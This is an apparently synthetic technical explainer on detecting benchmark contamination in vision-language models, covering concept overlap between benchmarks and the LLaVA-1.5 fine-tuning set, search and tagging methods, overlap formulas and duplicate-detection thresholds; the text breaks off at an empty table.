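# Testing whether vision-language benchmark scores reflect training-data contamination, using concept overlap with fine-tuning sets

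## How vision-language models are trained and what contamination means

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and usually replies in text. Given a photograph of a red bus and the question "What colour is the bus?", it should reply "red". Developers test VLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with known answers, and report the percentage of correct replies. Training data and benchmarks come from many of the same public photographs and question sets, so benchmark material can end up in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination.

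A VLM that scores 75% on a benchmark may have learned to recognise buses, count chairs and read signs, or its training data may have included the test photographs with their answers. It should do about as well on new photographs in the first case and worse in the second. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the problem to two students who both score 92% in an exam, one by working through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. The score alone doesn't show which case applies, and outsiders usually cannot inspect a model's training data.

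One test for contamination checks whether the concepts in a benchmark also appear in the data used to fine-tune the model. A concept is something an item is about, such as an object (a bus), an attribute (red) or a scene (a beach). Items whose concepts appear in the fine-tuning data count as seen and the rest as unseen, and the tester compares the model's accuracy on the two groups. For example, if 800 of 1,000 items are seen, a model that gets 80% of the seen items and 55% of the unseen items right scores 75% overall, with a gap of 25 points. A model that gets 75% of each group right has the same overall score but no gap. A gap can suggest contamination, but the unseen concepts may also be harder. The lack of a gap doesn't rule contamination out, because leaked data can raise accuracy on both groups.

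### The training stages

Most VLMs start from two existing models, an image encoder and a language model. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. The image encoder turns a picture into numerical features, a small connecting module converts those features into the numerical form the language model uses for words, and the language model predicts text.

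*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a simple example of a vision-language model. Its image encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar numerical representations, and its language model is Vicuna. The encoder g turns an image X into features Z = g(X), and a matrix W turns those into H = WZ, a sequence of vectors, each the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model processes these vectors together with the question.

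Liu and colleagues joined the parts in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and adjusted only W, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. Instruction tuning followed: with the encoder still frozen, they updated W and the language model on 158,000 requests about images, each with a finished answer. Training at this stage raises the probability of the stored answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) after another:

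p(answer | image, request) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, request, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

If a benchmark item strays into this data, training pushes the model towards the benchmark's own answer for that picture and that question.

Because LLaVA's image encoder is frozen, any difference between a zebra and a horse in its image features came from CLIP's earlier training, and instruction tuning could only attach words and answers to those features. An "unseen" concept, meaning one missing from the fine-tuning set, may therefore still be one that the model's components learned thoroughly during pretraining, which comes first and uses much larger, mostly web-collected data.

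Outsiders search fine-tuning sets because these are far smaller than pretraining collections and the makers of several open models publish theirs. Among pretraining collections, Laurençon and colleagues list LAION, with 5 billion images, and OBELICS, with 141 million web documents. Those two are public, but Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, point out that many developers keep their training data secret, and that an exhaustive search of a huge corpus is impractical even for the developers.

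Benchmark data may be more likely to leak into pretraining than into fine-tuning, the stage whose data can be searched. In *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, a survey of text-only models, Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024) judge the risk much lower in fine-tuning because the data are small and controlled. Their reasoning applies poorly to VLMs, whose fine-tuning sets often deliberately include the training portions of well-known benchmarks.

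### LLaVA-1.5 and its public list

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) released LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA. The model is far behind current ones, but it remains a convenient case because its fine-tuning list is short and public and researchers can retrain it cheaply. The list is a single file of about 665,000 examples, and TinyLLaVA Factory's *Prepare Datasets* names the file and the image folders it needs.

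| Source | Examples | Content | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Instruct | 158,000 | conversations, descriptions and reasoning written by GPT-4 | COCO |
| Visual Genome | 86,000 | describing or locating regions | Visual Genome |
| VQAv2 | 83,000 | short-answer questions | COCO |
| OCR-VQA | 80,000 | reading text on book covers | OCR-VQA |
| GQA | 72,000 | short-answer questions, often about relations | GQA |
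| A-OKVQA | 66,000 | multiple-choice questions needing outside knowledge | COCO |
| RefCOCO | 48,000 | describing or locating regions | COCO |
| ShareGPT | 40,000 | text-only conversations | none |
| TextCaps | 22,000 | captions for images containing text | TextVQA |
| OKVQA | 9,000 | questions needing outside knowledge | COCO |

Five of the ten sources use photographs from COCO (Common Objects in Context). Together they hold 364,000 examples, about 55% of the list. Lin, Maire and colleagues collected 328,000 pictures of everyday scenes, mainly from the photo site Flickr (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014). They wanted cluttered scenes, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car". Crowd workers then outlined 2.5 million objects of 91 types that a four-year-old would recognise, and the average picture contains 7.7 labelled objects. A single COCO photograph therefore brings several concepts into a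 training set, even if the accompanying question doesn't mention them.

The text in LLaVA-Instruct covers less than the images do, because GPT-4 wrote it from each COCO image's captions and labelled boxes without seeing the image. An object missing from the captions and boxes was therefore unlikely to appear in the answers. The figure of 665,000 examples is not a count of images or questions, because Liu and colleagues merged all questions about one VQA training image into a single conversation and repeated each A-OKVQA question once per answer option.

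Larger open fine-tuning sets followed. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes the data for LLaVA-NeXT, which added documents, charts and diagrams. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) traces the development of these sets from The Cauldron through Cambrian-1 and LLaVA-OneVision to its own 24 million samples, and *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) presents an instruction set of 22 million. Searching sets this large takes more computing and will find more of any benchmark's concepts, which leaves fewer unseen items to compare.

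### Degrees of exposure

Contamination covers several kinds of contact between a benchmark and a training set. Suppose a benchmark item shows a red bus outside a church and asks for the colour of the bus. From strongest to weakest, the training data might contain:

| Exposure | Example in the training data |
|---|---|
| Same image, question and answer | the same photograph, "What colour is the bus?", "Red" |
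| Same image, reworded question | the same photograph, "Which colour did they paint the bus?", "Red" |
| Same image, another question | the same photograph, "Is the church door open?", "No" |
| Same concept, another image | a different bus, "How many people are boarding the bus?", "Three" |
| Same skill only | a parrot, "What colour is the parrot?", "Green" |

The last two rows depend on a distinction from *Separating Skills and Concepts for Novel Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Concepts are words or phrases for things one can point to in a picture, such as objects. Skills are the abilities needed to answer a question, such as counting or recognising an attribute. A model that can name the colours of many objects and can also recognise cars should be able to answer "What color is the car?" even if it has never seen a question about the colour of a car. Colour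 involves both, since red is a concept and naming a colour is a skill.

Almost everyone calls the first row contamination, and rewording the test items hardly changes that judgment. Angulo and colleagues ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure, and for a paraphrase or a translation it would have. They cite an experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test items and raised its score to GPT-4's level. Filters that look for matching strings of words miss such items.

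It is less settled whether a benchmark item is contaminated when the training data pairs its image with a different question. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) write an item as (x, i, y), where x is the question, i the image and y the answer. They count cross-modal contamination when (x, i, y) or (x, i) appears in the multimodal training data, and unimodal contamination when (x, y) or x alone appears in the language model's text data. A familiar image with a new question meets neither condition. This definition is too lenient for a fine-tuning set like LLaVA-1.5's, which includes 23,000 detailed descriptions of COCO photographs. A description of the bus picture would probably mention a red bus, and so supply the answer without the question.

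Researchers disagree in principle about concept-level overlap. Xu and colleagues class training material on the same topic as a benchmark, or from the same source, as the mildest of their four levels of contamination, because they say it biases a model towards particular subjects. But in *Concepts or Skills?*, Bai, Cui and colleagues (2025) say instruction tuning has two purposes, teaching visual concepts and teaching skills. On their view, a model that has trained on buses and then recognises a new bus has done what its makers wanted.

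Their experiments show how much ordinary learning of this kind can change a score. They fine-tuned models on 5% of the LLaVA-1.5 list, choosing examples either for images similar to the benchmark's (their stand-in for concepts) or for the skills the questions required. On MME, which consists of yes/no questions, choosing by image gave a score of 1,302, compared with 1,248 for choosing by skill and 1,259 for random choice. On AI2D, a set of science diagrams, choosing by skill scored highest, at 53.8%, compared with 49.1% by image and 50.8% at random. They varied the training data as a whole and did not split the benchmarks by concept, so the results show that similar images can help but not which items they helped.

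Angulo and colleagues offer the most useful approach to this dispute. They count prior access as contamination only if it lets the model reach the score by some means other than the claimed capability. Whether concept overlap is contamination therefore depends on what the 75% is meant to prove. Practice on other buses is legitimate if the claim is that a model recognises common objects, but it undermines a claim that the model copes with objects absent from its fine-tuning data.

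Experiments on LLaVA-1.5 indicate how much exposure to benchmark data can raise scores. Song and colleagues added 1,340 test items from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, to the fine-tuning data, and accuracy on the test set rose from 61.4% to between 69.4% and 71.5%, depending on where in the data they placed the items. When they instead added 2,000 items from ScienceQA's training portion, accuracy rose only to 64.3%. They describe both as leakage, though many developers would call the second ordinary training. Exposure to a benchmark's training portion can also raise scores substantially. When Liu and colleagues added GQA's training data to LLaVA-1.5's training, its GQA score rose from 51.4% to 62.0%, while its score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended visual conversation, rose only from 30.3 to 30.7. They mark the GQA figure with an asterisk to disclose the exposure. Shared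 concepts may explain part of the GQA increase, but so may familiarity with the benchmark's question style and expected answers, and the comparison cannot separate these effects.

Training on items that merely share a benchmark's topic may raise scores less than one would fear, at least in text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) examined semantic duplicates, which are training items so close in substance to a test item that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Fine-tuning on these duplicates raised scores. Fine-tuning instead on the corpus items that most resembled the reasoning benchmark MuSR without duplicating it barely changed accuracy. However, the models were solving puzzles and programming problems, where knowing the subject is a small part of the task, whereas recognising a bus may be most of what a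 model needs to answer a visual question about one.

### Memorisation and generalisation

Contamination is a property of the training data and doesn't always lead to memorisation, because a model can train on an item once and retain nothing usable from it. Song and colleagues conflate the two when they define contamination in their abstract as unintentional memorisation. Memorisation here means that a model answers from a stored training example, so its answer stays the same when the image or question changes. A model generalises when its answer changes to fit the new image or question.

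Park and colleagues illustrate the difference with a road photograph and a question about the speed limit. They edit the sign to read 45 instead of 35 and leave the rest of the scene almost intact. A model that reads the sign will answer 45, but one that has memorized the original answer will tend to answer 35. Before any fine-tuning on the benchmark MMStar, LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.8% on the original items and 69.3% on the edited ones, because the edited items that survived filtering were easier. After three passes of fine-tuning on MMStar, it scored 54.3% on the original items and only 38.2% on the edited ones.

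The kind of memorization a test can detect depends on how the test items are changed. Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question exposes a model that has memorized the correct option's letter, such as "B", but not one that has memorized its content, such as "35". In Song and colleagues' ScienceQA experiment, roughly two thirds of the gain from leaked test items remained after the options were shuffled. Using a new photograph of the same concept is a stricter test, because a memorized image helps little while a learned concept still applies.

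Some behaviour falls between the two definitions. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on duplicates of half the items in MuSR and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half. It stayed flat on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, though it was near chance there to begin with. They call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to other benchmarks. Comparing the exposed and unexposed halves would have shown almost no gap, even though contamination had raised accuracy on both by about 20 points.

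## Finding which concepts a benchmark and a fine-tuning set share

To sort benchmark items into seen and unseen, a tester needs a list of the concepts in the benchmark, K_B, and a list of the concepts in the training set, K_T. There is no standard way to make these lists, but Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) give a detailed example in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They looked up 4,029 concepts in five pretraining collections of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs, to relate a model's accuracy on a concept to the number of training examples that contain it. They listed the concepts, searched the captions and then the images for each one, and kept the pairs that both searches found. The same steps work for a fine-tuning set, with some changes.

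### Listing the benchmark's concepts

Udandarao and colleagues drew their concepts from 27 evaluation datasets. In the 17 classification datasets, the concepts are the class names. Most name objects ("goldfish"), but some name scenes ("abbey") or actions ("brushing teeth"). The other ten datasets consist of captions or image-generation prompts, and the concepts are the nouns in them, so "A man is wearing a hat" gives "man" and "hat". The researchers removed ambiguous or irrelevant concepts that occurred in fewer than five test examples.

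For question-answering benchmarks, it is reasonable to take concepts from the question and the correct answer, and to list the other objects in the image separately. If the question is "What is the man next to the bus holding?" and the answer is "An umbrella", a program that reads only questions will miss the one object the model has to recognise. The text can also name things that aren't in the picture, such as the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, or the dog in "Is there a dog?" when the answer is no.

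Raw word lists contain a lot of junk. For *VIGOR*, a benchmark that tests whether models look at the right part of an image, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) started with 21,352 candidate concepts from existing datasets and captions. Several language models then judged whether each candidate was a well-formed phrase (not "of the"), visible (not "important"), a single concept (not "red striped shirt"), and neither too broad ("object") nor too specific ("2012 Honda Civic"). Chen and colleagues kept candidates that got votes from at least two models, then merged duplicates and variants, which left 3,011 concepts. Excluding compounds keeps the list short but discards information about which attribute belongs to which object.

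The next step is to group each word with its other forms and its synonyms. Lemmatisation reduces a word to its dictionary form, so "zebras" becomes "zebra". Synonyms are harder to group. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), who also counted concepts in pretraining data in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, asked ChatGPT for common ways of referring to each concept. For "sneaker", it suggested "running shoes" and "athletic footwear". The choice of name can change the count a great deal. In the captions of LAION-400M, a web collection of 400 million image-text pairs, "ATM" is ten times as frequent as "cash machine". But ChatGPT also suggested "big cat" for "tiger", a name that fits several other animals.

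Instead of using a synonym list, a tester can match phrases by similarity of meaning. A text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and the tester treats two phrases as the same concept if their vectors are close enough. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025) compares this method with string matching, but for grading models' answers rather than searching training data. String matching rejects "sofa" when the label is "couch" and may confuse "can" with "trash can". Similarity matching accepts "sofa", but it also gives "pasta salad" a high score when the label is "Caesar salad". A synonym list is easier to inspect, and a tester can correct it by hand.

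### Searching the training text

Udandarao and colleagues did not scan hundreds of millions of captions once for every concept. They first used spaCy, a language-processing library, to pick out the nouns in each caption and lemmatise them. They then built an inverted index, which works like the index of a book: for every word w it stores I(w), the set of captions that contain w. For a concept of several words, they looked up each word and kept the captions that appear in every set:

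hits("fire truck") = I("fire") ∩ I("truck")

Searching for each word of a concept separately is fast, but it ignores word order. "A truck parked beside a camp fire" would count as a hit for "fire truck". A fine-tuning set is small enough for the tester to search for the whole phrase instead.

The closest published example of a text search in a fine-tuning set is in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) tokenized all the sentences in LLaVA-1.5's training data and counted how often the class names of image classification benchmarks occurred, including ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their main analysis combines the captions from the first training stage with the instruction-tuning set, but they also report each stage separately, which a test of fine-tuning data requires. They did not search the images, so an object that appears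 in many photographs but is never named would have a count of zero.

A text search also finds captions that use a word in a different sense. A search for "tiger" returns captions about tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods. After string matching, Parashar and colleagues gave each caption to the language model Llama 2 with a definition of the concept and asked whether the word referred to it. The definition's wording mattered because one available definition of "samoyed" described a people of northwestern Siberia, while another described the dog breed in ImageNet.

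### Searching the training images

Udandarao and colleagues searched the images with RAM++, an automatic tagger. *Open-Set Image Tagging with Multi-Grained Text Supervision* (2023) introduced RAM++, which can tag concepts beyond a fixed set of categories. Given an image and a list of concepts, it estimates the probability that each concept is present. Udandarao and colleagues added short descriptions of the concepts, written by GPT-4, to help with synonyms and with concepts that include other concepts. They compared thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and chose 0.7 to reduce wrong tags, although the tagger would then miss some images.

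*Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how large these errors can be by comparing automatic tags with human labels on COCO, whose 80 labelled categories are mostly common objects, and on Objects365, which has many rarer or more ambiguous ones. Precision is the share of a tagger's tags that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels it finds.

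| Method | COCO precision | COCO recall | Objects365 precision | Objects365 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59% | 59% | 40% | 41% |
| RAM++ | 89% | 55% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one yes/no question per category | 76% | 92% | 46% | 80% |
| TagLLM, using Qwen3-VL-8B | 84% | 89% | 63% | 71% |

On COCO, asking Qwen3-VL, a recent VLM, about every category in every image took more than 160 times as much GPU time as running RAM++. TagLLM, the method Xie and colleagues propose, needs about a tenth of the time Qwen3-VL took. It first has the VLM choose likely categories from a list, then asks a yes/no question about each chosen category, using a more precise version of its name.

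Low recall harms a seen-unseen split less than these figures suggest, because one correct hit is enough to mark a concept as seen. If a tagger has recall r for a concept and its errors are independent, it misses all n images of that concept with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. For five images, that is about 2% at 55% recall and about 25% at 24% recall. In practice the errors aren't independent, because a tagger that can't recognize an ocarina will miss every ocarina.

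Even a tagger with high precision can cause a concept to be counted as seen when it is absent from the training set. If the tagger wrongly reports an ocarina in one image out of 100,000, a training set of 300,000 images with no ocarinas will produce about three false hits. The tester can require a minimum number of hits, such as five, or inspect the tagged images for every concept that has only a few.

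Image-text similarity offers another way to search. A CLIP model turns image x and concept c into vectors, and the tester counts a match when the cosine of the angle between them exceeds a threshold τ:

s(x, c) = cos(f_image(x), f_text(c)) > τ

*SAM 3* (2025) uses a threshold on CLIP similarity to collect images for a given concept. It also uses one model to caption each image and another to pick out the noun phrases, which can find concepts that aren't on a predefined list. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* assigns each training image its K most similar concepts from a fixed vocabulary. This works without captions and suited the purpose of balancing the training data, but it is a poor test of whether a concept is present, because every image gets exactly K concepts, however many it shows.

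The threshold has to suit the model because, as Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Remains OOD?*, similarity scores from different models may lie on different scales. A score of 0.3 can mean a good match in one model and a poor match in another. They took 2,000 background images, recorded each one's highest similarity to any of 553 concept phrases, and used the 1,901st smallest value as the threshold, so about 5% of similar background images should exceed it. They designed this threshold to compare how well models recognise concepts. It would be far too lenient for a search, because 5% of 300,000 training images is 15,000 images with at least one false match, or an average of at least 27 for each concept.

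### Combining the two searches

Udandarao and colleagues counted a training pair for a concept only if the caption search and the image search both found the concept in that pair. If T_j is the set of concepts in the text of training example j, and V_j the set in its image, the list under this rule is:

K_T = all concepts c that belong to both T_j and V_j for at least one j

A concept counts only if it appears in both the text and the image of the same example, so a zebra named in one example and pictured in another doesn't count. The reason for this rule is that web captions often fail to describe their images. The caption and image had no concept in common in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, a collection from Flickr.

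Requiring a hit in both the text and the image makes the seen group more reliable and the unseen group less so. A zebra that appears in 200 training photographs but is never named would count as unseen, even though the model has processed them all. Accepting a hit in either the text or the image gives a cleaner unseen group but lets every false hit into the seen group. A tester can avoid this choice by making three groups: concepts named and shown together, concepts found in neither search, and everything in between. The main comparison uses the first two groups, and the number of items left out indicates how much of the benchmark is uncertain.

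Counting errors that would ruin a seen-unseen test also mattered less to Udandarao and colleagues. They left concepts with a count of zero out of their main plots because the search might have missed them, but those concepts make up the unseen group in a seen-unseen test. Estimating 8,000 examples as 5,000 hardly changes a trend, whereas estimating one as zero moves every item about that concept from the seen group to the unseen group.

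### Changes for a fine-tuning set

A web caption usually names what is in the picture, but a question in a fine-tuning set may not. For example, "How many people are boarding?" doesn't mention the bus in the picture. Requiring a concept to appear in both text and image will therefore reject many examples that taught the model something about buses. Questions also name things that aren't in the picture, as in "Is there a dog?" with the answer "No". The tester should record separately whether a concept appeared in the request, the answer or a list of options. The model is trained more directly on concepts in answers than on those in questions, because it is trained only to produce the answers.

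Some examples name a thing without including a photograph of it. The text-only conversations in LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning set may mention zebras, but they don't connect the word to a picture. In the book-cover examples, "zebra" may be a printed word in a title, so the model learns to read the word rather than recognise the animal. Text hits from these sources need a separate label.

The smaller size lets a tester run a slower, more accurate tagger on every image. For many images, the tester can also use the human labels that come with COCO and Visual Genome. Visual Genome's labels cover more than 7,600 classes, but neither set of labels covers everything in a photograph, so a missing label doesn't prove that the object is absent.

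Jung, Yu and Shim (2025), in *Prompt the Unseen*, avoided part of the search by building the training set themselves. They turned Visual Genome's labelled boxes into examples that give an image and a box's position and ask for the object's name. They grouped the names by meaning, to reduce the number of similar names separated by the split, and then divided them into 1,780 seen and 1,246 unseen classes. They trained the connecting module of a LLaVA-type model on the seen classes, with the rule that an unseen word such as "grape" must never occur in the training text. However, they split the images independently of the names, so a training photograph with a labelled cup could also show grapes.

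### Overlap formulas

With both lists ready, the simplest measure is the share of the benchmark's concepts that also occur in the training set:

overlap by concept = |K_B ∩ K_T| / |K_B|

Suppose a benchmark has 100 concepts and 1,000 items, each about one concept. If 60 of the concepts occur in the training set, the overlap by concept is 60%. But those 60 may be common things, such as people and cars, that account for 900 of the items. The overlap weighted by items is then 90%. Because the benchmark's score is an average over items, the weighted figure is a better measure of how much of the score could reflect exposure.

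Most questions involve several concepts. Let K_i be the concepts of item i, and s_i a number between 0 (unseen) and 1 (seen). With N items,

overlap by item = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N) / N

and there are three common-sense rules for s_i:

- Any: s_i = 1 if at least one concept in K_i is in K_T, otherwise 0.
- All: s_i = 1 if every concept in K_i is in K_T, otherwise 0.
- Fraction: s_i = |K_i ∩ K_T| / |K_i|.

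Take the question "What colour is the umbrella beside the zebra?", with K_i = {umbrella, zebra}.

| Concepts in the training set | Any | All | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | unseen | unseen | 0 |
| umbrella only | seen | unseen | 1/2 |
| zebra only | seen | unseen | 1/2 |
| both, in separate examples | seen | seen | 1 |

Under the "any" rule, a model trained only on zebras counts as prepared for a question about the colour of an umbrella. The "fraction" rule gives the two objects equal weight, although the answer depends on the umbrella and the zebra only identifies which umbrella is meant. If the tester also counts the answer, "red", as a concept, the fraction rises from 1/2 to 2/3 for a training set that contains umbrellas and red things but no zebras. Under the "all" rule, the item counts as seen even if no training image shows an umbrella next to a zebra.

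The rule for labelling an item as seen can change the split more than any improvement in the search. If each item has three concepts, and each concept independently has an 80% chance of being in the training set, the "any" rule labels 1 − 0.2³ = 99% of items as seen and the "all" rule labels 0.8³ = 51% as seen. The "all" rule usually leaves more unseen items to test, but many of them will have two of their three concepts in the training set. Comparing items that have all their concepts in the training set with items that have none gives the sharpest contrast, if enough items have none.

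An item with an empty K_i, such as "What does it say here?", needs separate treatment. The "any" rule would count it as unseen, the "all" rule would count it as seen, and the fraction would be 0/0.

### How matching errors move the split

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missed synonym | the benchmark has "sneaker", the training text "running shoes" | seen concept counted as unseen |
| Word with two senses | "orange" the colour found for "orange" the fruit | unseen concept counted as seen |
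| Object shown but not named | a zebra behind the bus in a question about the bus | counted as unseen by a text search |
| Object named but not shown | "Is there a zebra?" "No" | counted as seen by a text search |
| False tag | a bus reported in a street scene that has none | unseen concept counted as seen |
| Concept too broad | "animal" | nearly everything counted as seen |
| Concept too narrow | "2012 Honda Civic" | nearly everything counted as unseen |

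Xie and colleagues found that unclear category names cause many false tags. For example, a dataset may use "mask" to mean only a face mask, and "tie" can refer to a necktie or to any knot-like object. They also saw a VLM add "bus" to the tags of a street scene without one. They attribute such errors to the tags the model has already written, since a model that has listed cars and traffic lights tends to add what usually appears with them. Common objects are therefore especially likely to be tagged by mistake in the settings where they usually appear.

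When concepts are too broad, one training example can make many different subjects count as seen. If the tester replaces "zebra", "pug" and "heron" with "animal", all three count as seen after a single training photograph of a cat. The unseen group then shrinks to the few items about subjects missing from the whole training set, so its accuracy is measured on very little data. Concepts that are too narrow make familiar subjects count as unseen. A model that has trained on thousands of cars, including a 2011 Honda Civic, would count as having no experience with the 2012 version.

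Matching in one direction only is a partial remedy. A training image of a pug should count for "dog", but an image labelled "dog" should not count for "pug". The tester still has to choose how specific the listed concepts are, and can repeat the analysis with concepts one level broader and one level narrower. If a result holds when the list uses "dog" but disappears when it uses "pug", it depends on the vocabulary as much as on the model.

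Even a perfect list of objects leaves out the skills that a question requires. If zebras are missing from the fine-tuning set, "How many zebras are there?" is an unseen item, but the model may have practised counting on thousands of sheep, cars and chairs and learned to reply with a single number. Bai and colleagues improved performance on science diagrams by choosing training examples for skill, which also suggests that shared skills matter. The tester can label every item with its skill as well as its concepts, then compare seen and unseen items within each skill, such as counting questions about sheep and about zebras.

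### Checking a sample by hand

An automatic search doesn't measure its own error rate, so someone has to check a sample by hand. Udandarao and colleagues labelled 200 random image-text pairs from each of four pretraining collections as matching or mismatched. They judged 40.5% of the YFCC-15M pairs to be mismatched, compared with 36.5% for the automatic method. For LAION-400M, the figures were 7% and 5.3%. Similar totals are reassuring but incomplete evidence of accuracy, because wrong matches and missed matches can cancel out.

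For each concept, Parashar and colleagues collected 32 image-text pairs and adjusted the definition given to Llama 2 until more than 85% of the retrieved texts were correct. They measured this precision on the same pairs they used to choose the definitions, so precision on new texts is probably a little lower. They also didn't measure how many relevant captions the search missed.

Checking the labels in a seen-unseen test requires a separate sample from each group. Suppose a tester samples 200 items marked seen and finds that the supposed training examples for 12 of them show something else. The error rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%. The unseen group takes more work to check, because looking at a few random training images can't confirm that a concept is absent. For each sampled item, the tester can search for more synonyms and look through the training images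 most similar to the concept. If this turns up real examples for 60 of 200 items, at least 30% of the unseen labels are wrong.

The two rates show how far the errors could distort the comparison. Let p be the share of items marked seen that really are seen, and q the share of items marked unseen that really are unseen. If the wrongly sorted items are as difficult as the rest of the group they belong to, then

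measured gap = (p + q − 1) × true gap

With p = 0.94 and q = 0.70, a true gap of 25 points would appear as only 16. The assumption about difficulty often fails, though, because taggers miss rare and ambiguous objects most often, and a VLM may find the same objects hard. Items with those objects are then wrongly placed in the unseen group and lower its accuracy, which can produce a gap even where exposure made no difference.

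## Checking for shared images, questions and source datasets

Before comparing seen and unseen items, a tester needs to find the benchmark items that the fine-tuning set contains outright. If the fine-tuning set includes a benchmark photograph of a red bus with the question "What colour is the bus?", it also includes the concepts "bus" and "red", so the item counts as seen. Copied items therefore go into the seen group, where they can raise accuracy even if training on the concepts taught the model nothing it could use on a new photograph.

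The size of this effect is easy to work out. Let c be the share of seen items that are copies, A_copy the model's accuracy on the copies, and A_new its accuracy on every other item, seen or unseen. Copying alone then produces

seen-unseen gap = c × (A_copy − A_new)

If the model gets every copy right and 55% of everything else, the gap is 4.5 points when a tenth of the seen items are copies. A 25-point gap would require copies to make up 56% of the seen items. A low copy rate therefore rules out copying as the whole explanation of a large gap, but copying alone could explain a small one.

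The tester can drop the copied items or report them separately. If a copied item turns up in the unseen group, the concept search must have missed something, because identical photographs show the same objects.

### Detectors and thresholds

Comparing files byte by byte misses most copies, because datasets resize and recompress their pictures. Testers instead turn each image into a vector with an encoder f and look for the training image t most similar to the benchmark image x:

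flag x if the largest value of cos(f(x), f(t)) over all t is at least τ

Some papers give the distance, 1 minus the cosine, and flag images whose distance is below a threshold. Raising the similarity threshold τ removes false matches between pictures that merely look alike, but also misses more cropped or recoloured copies.

The choice of encoder matters as much as the threshold. Developers train copy-detection encoders on altered versions of the same picture, so that a cropped photograph of a bus stays close to the original while a photograph of another bus does not. Wiedmann and colleagues used copy detection to check FineVision. CLIP tends to give similar vectors to photographs that suit the same caption, even if they show different buses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used CLIP with a threshold of 0.9 in *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*,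 because pairs above that value looked very similar in their pilot experiments, although very similar pictures need not be copies.

Questions can be compared in the same way with a text encoder. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) treated questions with a similarity of 0.8 or more as minor rephrasings of each other. This catches rewordings, but it also flags stock questions such as "How many people are there?", which can accompany thousands of unrelated photographs.

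To avoid both kinds of false match, the DatologyAI Team (2026), in *20/20 Vision Language Models*, required a match in the image and in the text before removing a training example. They compared images with DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, and set the threshold at 0.95. For the text, they joined each question to its answer and split the result into overlapping runs of four words, or three words if the benchmark text had fewer than ten. If N(e) is the set of runs in benchmark item e and N(t) the set in training example t, the containment score is

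C(e → t) = |N(e) ∩ N(t)| / |N(e)|

The score has to reach 0.8. It divides by the benchmark item's runs only, so extra text around a copied question doesn't lower it. For the benchmark item "What colour is the bus? Red", there are four runs of three words. Suppose the training set has the same photograph with one of these texts:

| Training text | Containment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe the street. What colour is the bus? Red" | 4/4 | remove |
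| "What colour is the bus stop? Green" | 3/4 | keep |
| "Which colour did they paint the bus? Red" | 1/4 | keep |

The last text is a reworded copy that the rule misses. The DatologyAI Team also deliberately kept examples that pair a benchmark image with a different question, which they consider legitimate training data. That is reasonable for cleaning a training set, but a seen-unseen test should still label the affected benchmark items, since such examples can reveal the answer.

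No single pair of thresholds worked for every benchmark. The team tried text thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and had a language model judge samples of the flagged pairs. For benchmarks without usable text, such as those that ask a model to locate an object, they used only the image and raised the image threshold to at least 0.995. They also compared each suspect training example with the text of every benchmark item, not only the item with the most similar image, since several questions may share one picture. This catches more leaks but also produces some false alarms, which the team accepted.

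### Measured rates and their denominators

Published overlap rates range from a fraction of a percent to more than 80%. The highest come from Yang and colleagues, who searched three datasets for images from the SEEDBench, MMBench and MME benchmarks. The datasets, which they treat as pretraining data, were COCO's captions, the web-caption collection CC3M, and 100 million image-text pairs from LAION. In the benchmark-dataset pair with the most overlap, 84.46% of the benchmark's images had a match. They point out that real pretraining collections are larger than 100 million pairs, so the true overlap could be higher.

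They then gave GPT-4 the captions of the matching training images and asked whether the benchmark answer followed from them. The highest rate was 33.13%. Part of this may be ordinary concept overlap rather than copied questions. For example, the answer to "Is there a bus?" follows from a similar training photograph's caption, "A bus on a city street", even if the training data contains neither the question nor the benchmark photograph.

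Chou and colleagues had the narrower purpose of finding out whether leaked questions explained the difference between two models' scores on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions. A model they had fine-tuned on 100,000 conversations between users and VLMs scored 43.0%, while the same base model fine-tuned on LLaVA-Instruct scored 27.9%. They searched for the questions of four benchmarks in VisionArena-Chat, the collection of 200,000 conversations from which they had drawn the 100,000.

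| Benchmark | Matches | Share of benchmark | Share of VisionArena-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
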